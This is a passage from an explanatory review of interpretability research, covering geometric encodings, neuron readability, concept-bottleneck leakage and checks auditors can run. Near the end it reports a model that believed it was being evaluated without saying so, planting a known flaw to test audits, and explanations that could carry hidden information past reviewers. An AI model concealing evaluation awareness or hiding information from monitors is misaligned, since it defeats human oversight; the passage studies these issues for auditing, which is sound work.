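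In language models, the results were mixed. The paper used a readout that translates an activation into a ranked list of words, and recorded how high the expected words appeared. The table averages the median ranks from six types of task, and a lower number means the expected words appeared nearer the top of the list.

| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
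| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

The tangent part contained most of the readable information, but the readout is linear, which may favour concepts that the model represents as straight directions. On arithmetic tasks, using only the remainder improved the result for OLMo, while Llama did worse with either part alone. The two ways of estimating the tangent space also gave almost unrelated results for OLMo.

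### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, and each can miss things that another would find.

| Method | What it presupposes | What it needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on chosen examples | The researcher already knows the concept | Examples covering its values | Concepts that nobody thought to test |
| SAE | Each concept is a direction | Many activations and a sparsity setting | The overall shape that several features form |
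| SAE with grouping by joint firing | Features of one shape have strong statistical links | A trained SAE and records of when its features fire | Shapes whose features also respond to other concepts |
| Block-sparse featurizer | Each activation is a sum of a few concepts, each with a few dimensions | Many activations, a block size and a sparsity setting | Shapes that split between blocks or share a block |
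| Tangent-space method | Concepts lie nearly at right angles, and zero is a meaningful centre | A good estimate of possible small movements | Which particular concepts the straight and curved parts contain |

Most of the evidence for block-sparse featurizers comes from vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect the method in its present form would fit language and video poorly. For language models, combining methods may be more promising. In the small addition network, an SAE with 28 features used 22 to cover the circles and 6 to copy the list. The tangent-space method separated these two sets almost perfectly, so it could help researchers decide which SAE features to interpret individually and which to examine as a group.

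## Are geometric encodings easier to read than ordinary activations?

To read a shape that a method has recovered, a person needs to name what an encoding contains, predict what will happen if part of it changes, and notice when it is wrong, all fast enough to cover thousands of concepts. The taste space makes most of this easy. A reader can see that (8, 2, 0, 1) describes something sweet, that lowering the 8 would make the food less sweet, and that the same numbers would be wrong for a lemon. But the taste space covers one small domain, and the shapes inside trained networks don't have labelled axes.

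No published study appears to have compared a geometric encoding with ordinary activations that people read through current tools. Existing experiments with people cover narrower questions, such as which axes are easiest to use and whether single neurons or learned directions make more sense to them.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can work out what each dimension of a representation does. Each participant saw a target image and a second image, with a slider for each dimension of the second image's representation. Moving a slider immediately changed the second image. Participants had to make it match the target closely enough, but could move on if they had tried for a long time without success.

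One dataset consisted of wavy lines defined by five numbers: the line's slope and height, and the wave's size, frequency and starting point. Suppose a person has to increase the slope by 1, and change nothing else, to match a target line. If each property has its own slider, the person moves the slope slider by 1. If the slope and height axes are turned by 45 degrees, the person has to move one slider up by 0.71 and another down by 0.71, and moving either one alone also changes the line's height. In a trained network, the effect of one slider can also depend on where the others are.

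Ross and colleagues compared models built from the true factors with autoencoders, which compress data into a few numbers but aren't trained to keep the factors separate. The slider task distinguished the two much more reliably than a simpler test, in which people guessed the value of one dimension after seeing examples of how it varied. On handwritten digits, which have no known true factors, methods designed for disentanglement also appeared to produce representations that people find easier to use.

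All these models were compact, and each had a decoder that turned any point into something people could look at. The study therefore shows that people handle well-aligned axes better than tangled ones, but not how either would compare with a language model's activations, which have thousands of dimensions and no accompanying picture.

### Single neurons and learned directions

The largest recent experiment is closer to the tools interpretability researchers use. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people to compare single neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing was right half the time.

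In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without recognising the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, they could reject the new image with a monkey in it. The other two experiments used contrasting images from similar categories to make this harder.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
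| ResNet50 | Any that barely activate the unit | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions were easier to read than neurons in all three experiments, and became easier in deeper layers. They also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did. But people did well with neurons too. The comparison may favour the directions, because Colin and colleagues derived each one from the 300 images that most activated a particular neuron. They haven't yet tested directions learned from a whole layer's activity, which is how researchers normally learn them.

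Participants in the experiment completed about 50 trials in 10 to 13 minutes, or roughly 14 seconds per trial. At that pace, one person would need about 39 hours to do one trial for each of 10,000 directions, and would only be matching pictures, without naming anything.

Other recent studies rely more on people's opinions than on tests of what they can do. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated learned concepts as far more interpretable than the network's own channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. Highlighting the relevant part of each image raised the ratings of concepts that had scored poorly, by 2.5 points out of 5 for one curve concept. Some of that rise could be chance, because items chosen for low scores tend to score higher the next time. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) asked groups of 21 to 23 people which explanations they preferred,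 which concepts suited an image and how good the descriptions were. *LatentVerse* (2026), a tool for visualising embeddings, includes a survey on whether it helped its users. None of these tasks requires people to predict what a model will do after a change.

Two studies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, suggest that its neurons are much easier to interpret than random axes, but that other axes can be better still. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct labelled concepts had a matching neuron in one layer. After a random rotation of the axes, the count fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation in its next step would give the same answers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, which are also a rotation of the neuron axes, gave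 more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

### What a shape adds to a list of labels

A shape can show order, distance and degree, which a list of labels leaves out. On a temperature curve, for example, a reader can see that mild weather lies between cold and extreme heat. Many shapes, such as most of the blocks in DINOv3, also seem to need only a few dimensions, so a person could look at them directly.

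Seeing a concept's neighbours can make errors easier to notice. If a model's activation for "August" lay between those for January and February, a reader would see that something was wrong, though perhaps not why. A single label for August would not reveal the error. Readers can also use points between known examples to make predictions about cases that nobody has labelled, as on the mountain-car curve.

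These benefits depend on the concept. Gupta and colleagues found that the gaps between weekdays in Llama seem to be empty, so a reader who assigned meanings to points there would be wrong. No experiment has measured how often people spot errors or make correct predictions using such shapes.

### More dimensions than anyone can see

People can see at most three spatial dimensions, and colour and animation can add one or two more. An activation with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million pairs of axes to plot, so someone has to choose a view, and that choice determines which points look close together.

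Suppose two concepts are 10 units apart in a 50-dimensional space, and the difference is spread evenly across all the axes. They differ by about 1.4 units on each axis, so a plot of any two axes shows them only 2 units apart. If the whole difference lay on one axis, they would be 10 units apart in plots that include that axis and would coincide in all the others. A reader can't tell from one plot which distances are shortened.

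Ross and colleagues note that reducing a representation to two or three dimensions helps people understand the layout of the data but doesn't show what the original dimensions mean. They also describe an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people understood a model more accurately when the display was complete and correct, even though it was far more complicated. Simplifying a display by leaving out dimensions can therefore make the model harder to understand. Sliders avoid projection by letting a person change every dimension, but they become impractical with far fewer than 4,096 dimensions.

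A clear shape may also have no obvious name, like the surface inside Fel and colleagues' pretzel block. A person can learn to use such a surface, as they would a joystick, without being able to describe it. That helps with prediction but not with reporting what the model represents.

Steering along a correctly named axis can still have unpredictable effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested features for concepts such as sentiment and tense. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. When steered, even features acting in separate spaces could affect more than one concept. A map with perpendicular axes for tense and sentiment might therefore wrongly suggest that steering one leaves the other unchanged.

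### Reading activations as words

Ordinary activations have also become easier to read. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* compared a small part of a language model's processing with the thoughts people can consciously access. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to identify this part. The lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words.

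To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would change the model's final activation, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context and leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. The average is a matrix J, and the lens reads an activation h as

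lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J · h) )

Here norm rescales the vector, W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into values that add up to 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer.

The lens can show content that the model hasn't written. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the top word in several layers was "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in earlier layers than "seven".

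Changing what the lens reads also changes the model's answers. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the lens's vector for the chosen item with its vector for another, such as "soccer" with "rugby". The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They repeated the test with concept vectors obtained by a different method, splitting each into a part that the lens's vectors could express and a remainder. Swapping the expressible part worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder in 5%.

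The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance and at most 10% of the variance in whole activations. The J-lens therefore reads only a small part of the activation, but that part matters for what the model can report.

The lens readout can miss properties that the model uses to produce its answer. In one example, the model had to continue a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. It chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked the model which part of speech came next.

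The J-lens also has practical limits. It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in an informal *Circuits Updates* post that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the lens's average. Their revised J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readouts. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning.

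A word list can preserve some geometry. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A reader can see the right value and several nearby ones without plotting anything. But the list doesn't show whether the model stores the count on a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

### Are neurons readable after all?

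Researchers developed most tools for reading activations because single neurons seemed too confusing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence, presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, were easy to interpret, and researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata instead blames weak interpretability tools and the network's design, which overloaded the later layers. After design changes that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons that covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but they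 didn't pack unrelated concepts together either.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

Cammarata attributes most apparent confusion in language models to neurons that come to detect related things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think they were unrelated.

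Neurons in many recent language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata cautions that the new figures depend on how many weak activations the audits include and on what counts as one job.

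The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether descriptions of neurons support predictions. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

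Distinguishing such passages from random text is a fairly easy test. A neuron for Colorado would be inactive on almost any random passage, so the label "Colorado" is enough to score well. Predicting rare behaviour is harder. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a second, rare role involving tornadoes, and they acknowledge that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.

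They also found that most neurons matter little at any given moment. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

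The clearest challenge so far is scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing error to rise by at most 2.9% in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one description per second, a person would take 79 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model. Reading at this scale requires software, or AI agents like those that wrote the descriptions.

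inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left out an expert that is always active. Counting it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results concern how many neurons a model needs, not whether people can understand them, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that researchers want interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work there.

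### One word, two Johns

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focus on what neurons contribute to a model's output. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the activation that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

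One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name, so the neuron's output is easier to understand than its inputs.

The example also shows a weakness in measuring meaning through words. The program and the Gospel writer are different concepts, but they count as one contribution because their names share a token. Someone who sees only "John" still needs the rest of the activation to tell which John it refers to. So the 1% figure is compatible with neurons that serve several unrelated topics, as long as they help produce the same word.

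In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. Neuron labels can therefore help with prediction, although these tests did not measure how well a person could anticipate the neurons' effects.

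### Neurons and curves

Individually readable neurons can produce a curve together. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless present readable neurons and curves as alternatives in one respect, because if neurons rarely had identifiable roles, the meaningful units might instead be groups of neurons, directions or manifolds.

Suppose four neurons each add a vector for a season:

| Neuron | Vector it adds at full strength |
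| --- | --- |
| Winter | (1, 0) |
| Spring | (0, 1) |
| Summer | (−1, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, −1) |

For a text set in late winter, the winter and spring neurons might both fire at 0.7. Their vectors then add up to (0.7, 0.7), which is about one unit from the centre and halfway between winter and spring on the circle. Each neuron has a simple label, but we can see the order of the seasons only by looking at all four vectors together.

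Switching off the spring neuron moves the late-winter text to (0.7, 0), which lies in the same direction as winter. The circle makes this effect easy to predict, whereas a reader who knew only the label "spring" might not expect a text about winter to change. However, the circle alone doesn't show which neuron to switch off.

Real networks contain similar arrangements, such as the curve detectors and the full-turn block in InceptionV1, or the 28 addition neurons and the number circles in Llama 3.1 8B. In both networks, the neurons and the curve are the same structure described at different scales.

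The disagreement about superposition may also be partly about where it occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the activation that passes between layers, but not in the neurons that add to it. Linsefors reasons that the shared activation needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still need other methods to separate the concepts in the shared activation. That activation also contains what attention has copied from other tokens, so even a perfect label for every neuron wouldn't explain everything in it.

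The two descriptions would conflict if they implied different results for the same change. For example, a neuron's label might imply that switching it off affects one concept, while the curve implies that nearby values would shift too. In Llama's addition, the two descriptions are compatible. The labels of the odd–even neurons explain which distinction the model lost without them, and the circles explain why it shifted towards neighbouring numbers.

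## Can an auditor rely on a geometric encoding?

To rely on an encoding, an auditor has to establish that it contains everything that affects the decision, that its labels keep their meaning on new inputs, and that the system acts on the values the encoding displays. A mathematical proof may establish only some of these conditions. For example, Lourenço and colleagues proved that box embeddings can agree with a set of written rules, but not that those rules include everything that affects a decision.

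Researchers have tested these conditions on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input, then use only those concepts to produce an answer. A model for identifying birds might score a photograph for "striped wings" and "curved beak", then combine the scores to predict a species. Each concept has its own labelled axis, as in the taste space. The second step is often a weighted sum, so a person can calculate how much each concept contributed. They can also correct a wrong score and see whether the answer improves.

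### Information hidden in a score

Suppose a model sorts photographs of zebras, tigers, horses and lions by first scoring concepts such as "striped", then using the scores to choose an animal. It gives zebras a score of 0.73 for "striped", tigers 0.70, and horses and lions 0.10. Any score above 0.5 counts as striped, so the model gets this concept right every time. But the second stage can also use the difference of 0.03 to tell zebras from tigers, while a person reading the concepts sees only that both are striped. This use of extra information in the scores is called leakage. If the person corrects a tiger's score from 0.70 to 1, the model loses that clue and may change its answer for no visible reason.

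Training can reward such differences. When both stages train together, they minimise

total error = λ × concept error + label error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, scoring a tiger 0.70 instead of 0.73 raises the concept error by only 0.04. Telling zebras from tigers, instead of guessing between them, could lower the label error by as much as 0.69. Unless λ is very large, the model gains from the hidden clue.

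Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how a concept score that carries extra information could cause harm in medicine. A model might recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model might store clues about spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

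To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted score and the true value of a concept each reveal about the label:

leakage = max(0, I(score; label)/H(label) − I(true value; label)/H(label))

Here H(label) is the information needed to identify the label, and I is how much of that information the score or true value provides. If the four animals are equally common, identifying one takes 2 bits. Knowing whether it is striped halves the options, which provides 1 bit. The score provides 1.5 bits on average, because it identifies zebras and tigers but leaves two options for the others. The leakage is 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.25.

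This formula is applied to one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure for the whole bottleneck. The measure tests whether the learned concepts predict the label better than the true ones do, starting with the concepts least related to the label. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested another information-based measure, mostly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

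### What the measurements found

Accuracy alone can't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models that differed only in λ on computer-generated pictures of objects. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's accuracy fell 67 percentage points short of what the true concepts allow. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

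Removing concepts from the list also increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares six models that learn from labelled concepts. Three pass only yes-or-no values to the second stage, which prevents hidden differences in the scores. The other three pass graded scores or vectors. The table gives the accuracy of their final answers, with an ordinary network for comparison.

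| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded scores or vectors | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no value of each concept was right about 12% of the time. The graded models reached 71% or more, so most of their success must depend on information beyond those values. Their concept accuracy was at least 98%, which could easily reassure someone who didn't make this comparison.

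Alshami and colleagues also tested whether the labels keep their meaning on new inputs, using synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, worse than guessing, although most had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary bird photographs. The models seem to have learned which attributes usually go with each species instead of detecting each attribute in the picture. The artificial style of the pictures may explain some of the errors.

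Another test measured how much of the evidence for a concept came from the part of the image that shows it. On Pascal-Part, the average was 5% to 10%, depending on the model and the method used to trace the evidence. On the bird photographs, it was 22% to 68%. The parts in Pascal-Part are small, which makes the test harder, and the three tracing methods gave quite different results. But low figures from all three suggest that a label such as "wheel" often depends on the surroundings as well as the wheel.

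Some bottleneck models discover concepts without labelled examples, which makes them harder to check. Alshami and colleagues used two measures of whether each discovered concept has a single meaning. The first, based on a vision-language model's descriptions, suggested that most concepts mixed several meanings. The second, based on visual similarity, suggested that most had one meaning, which matched earlier user studies. They designed the second measure partly because the first conflicted with those studies, so the second measure's agreement with the studies is weak evidence that it is accurate.

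### Remedies and their cost

The most reliable remedy is to train the two stages separately and pass only yes-or-no values between them. This lowered accuracy by almost nothing on the bird photographs, but by 19 to 37 percentage points on Pascal-Part, even though that dataset has four concepts for every class. Alshami and colleagues note that these models are also harder to train.

Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in training, by raising λ, reduced leakage but never removed it, and that very high values interfered with learning the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a representation that contains all the information about a concept from one that contains only that information. Rewarding accurate concept predictions encourages the first kind but not the second.

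Another approach includes the missing information by design. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector, which can hold more detail than a single number. These models are often more accurate, but Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts before training barely changed one model's accuracy, so the named concepts explained little of its success.

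Other designs add a separate channel for information that the concepts don't cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that trains this channel to exclude information about the named concepts, so the model can't use the channel in place of the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing such channels can substantially lower accuracy. But if the channels stay open, the model may rely on them instead of the concepts.

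A low leakage score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage of 0.05 to 0.11 for three types of model and only 0.002 for a fourth, called ECBM. The ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its answers.

Parisini and colleagues recommend that developers train several classifiers, from simple to complex, on the true concept values before building a bottleneck model. If none is accurate enough, the developers need more concepts, or the task isn't suitable for a bottleneck model.

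### Language models built on named concepts

Until recently, researchers used concept bottlenecks mostly to classify images and tabular data. *From Found to Designed* (2026) says that language model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a model's basic design, and argues for this approach over looking for concepts after training.

The main example is Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, released in February 2026. Guide Labs says the model can trace each token to the input, to concepts people can understand, and to training data. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the company trained larger models of this kind. It sets a goal of millions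 of concepts, up from more than 100,000 in the design.

In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the developer, Guide Labs, uses these concepts to investigate and correct harmful output. It traces a response, such as instructions for making explosives, to the concepts and training documents behind it, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that nobody explicitly trained the model to learn, including British spelling and typing errors. As with emergent geometry, someone has to name these concepts afterwards.

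A critic in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* questions whether the labelled concepts cause the model's decisions. The critic understands the design as a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output, with training that matches its features to labels. That training could make the model look interpretable without making it depend on the labelled meanings. If suppressing a concept changes the output, that is evidence that the concept matters, but the concept's score could still carry leaked information. An auditor would also need to measure leakage and test the labels on unfamiliar text.

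### What a fitted curve leaves out

Curves and directions in an ordinary network leave a similar gap, because they describe only part of an activation. Suppose a model that books appointments has the activation (6, 8, 2), where the first two numbers give a position on a weekday circle and the third is a signal for public holidays. The circle accounts for 96% of the activation's squared length (100 of 104), but an auditor who saw only the circle would miss the holiday signal, which stops the model from booking appointments when the office is closed.

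The auditor can test whether the remainder matters by replacing the activation with the fitted version, (6, 8, 0), and letting the model continue. This changes nothing on ordinary days, when the third number is already zero, but it causes wrong bookings on public holidays. The auditor can also keep the weekday part and insert the remainder from another input. If the booking changes, the remainder affects the decision.

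For a language model, researchers can record the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. They compare the loss in normal operation, with the fitted version, and with the activation replaced by its average:

share preserved = (loss with average − loss with fit) / (loss with average − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.1 when the geometric fit replaces its activations and to 6.0 when their average does. The fit then recovers 3.9 of the 4.0 difference, or 97.5%. This score is an average, so it can hide large errors. If the 0.1 increase in loss were spread evenly over just 1% of tokens, the loss on each of them would rise by 10, making the correct token about 22,000 times less likely. Auditors therefore need to check the worst cases and the inputs they care most about, as well as the average.

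Replacing one activation tests only one layer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces each attention and neuron component of GPT-2 with a network that imitates it using sparse features. The aim is to trace a behaviour through the replacement model, so the test must also show that this model still behaves like GPT-2.

Steering tests can also mislead an auditor. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. An auditor who tried only one strength could give the vector a misleading label. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one.

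### Predicting errors from angles

Geometry can also help an auditor decide what to test, even if nobody has named the axes. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes a method for predicting which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong, without testing them first. The method is based on the idea that concepts with similar directions interfere when the model needs both at once.

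Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two-step questions such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" They recorded activations for the separate questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, and calculated how much their directions overlap. For n directions, the interference score is

interference = the largest value, over all directions i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(angle between i and j)|

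where the sum covers every other direction j. With two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.43 at 30 degrees.

The test included only cases in which the model answered both separate questions correctly, and it ranked the combined questions by interference. The table shows how well this ranking put the model's errors first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order has a score equal to the model's overall failure rate.

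| Model | Random order | Ranked by interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

For Llama, the method achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement over a random order. This makes it useful for choosing a set of difficult tests, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is wrong, because the correlation between interference and correct answers was only −0.21.

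Lu and colleagues also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages. They ranked the facts by comparing the model's activation for each one in English with directions common in text from the target language. With Llama-3.2-3B, this ranking beat a random order in all ten languages, by 0.06 for Korean up to 0.20 for Dutch. It also beat a random order in 19 of 20 other combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model was trained on a lot of Chinese text and can recall some facts directly in Chinese.

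The method's results depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Similar prompts form clusters, and Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this subtraction, the score for two-step questions fell to 0.778, slightly below the score for a random order.

Much of the ranking may also reflect the training data rather than one model's geometry. Lu and colleagues trained 75 small networks on the same data with different random starting points, then predicted each network's errors using each of the 75 geometries separately. Ranked from worst to best predictor, a network's own geometry came 42nd on average, a small but statistically significant improvement over the 38th expected by chance.

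For example, an auditor could use the method to choose which combinations of safety topics and languages to test first. It would save the most effort when each test requires professional translation. But a low score isn't enough to certify a combination, because a model can fail for reasons other than interference.

### Checks and their blind spots

| Encoding | Check | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
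| Designed | Compare the system's accuracy with that of a classifier given the true concepts | Leakage that only makes up for errors in the predicted concepts |
| Designed | Replace the predicted concepts with the true ones | Leakage in models trained to expect such corrections |
| Designed | Measure what each score reveals about the label | Information that only several scores together reveal |
| Designed | Close every route around the concepts | Information hidden in the concept scores |
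| Designed or emergent | Change one attribute of the input and see whether its encoding changes | Attributes and situations outside the test |
| Emergent | Replace the activation with its fitted version | Rare failures, if the auditor records only the average |
| Emergent | Exchange the remainders of two activations | Effects that don't occur with the chosen inputs |
| Emergent | Steer along the shape at several strengths | Whether the shape belongs to a related concept |
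| Emergent | Test the combinations with the most interference | Failures with other causes |

Planting a known flaw in a model can show how well these checks work together. For example, developers could train a copy of a medical model to use the hospital's name when choosing a treatment. If the checks miss this flaw, they might also miss a similar one that nobody planted. Finding it would be more informative if the auditors didn't know what to look for.

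### Requiring readable encodings or auditing ordinary networks

Requiring readable encodings would put much of the burden on developers, who would have to choose the concepts, collect labels and possibly accept lower accuracy. The CUB dataset uses 112 attributes for 200 species of bird, and a general language model would need far more concepts. Checking 100,000 labels at one minute each would take a person about 1,700 hours, not including any testing on new inputs.

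Auditing an ordinary network doesn't lower its accuracy, and it works on models that already exist. But auditors have to repeat much of the work for each new model, and they can't be sure their tools find every important concept. AI systems can do some of the auditing work. For example, they wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model better with the method than without it.

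The descriptions are a bottleneck too, and could also leak information. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so a description could carry information in its choice of words instead of its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Written reasoning has a similar weakness.

A strict yes-or-no encoding is easiest to justify when people can list the relevant concepts and the readable model is as accurate as an ordinary one, as it was for birds. Where the strict version is much less accurate, a rule that requires only named concepts would encourage developers to use graded scores or extra channels. Auditors would then have to check the encoding and investigate the rest of the network.
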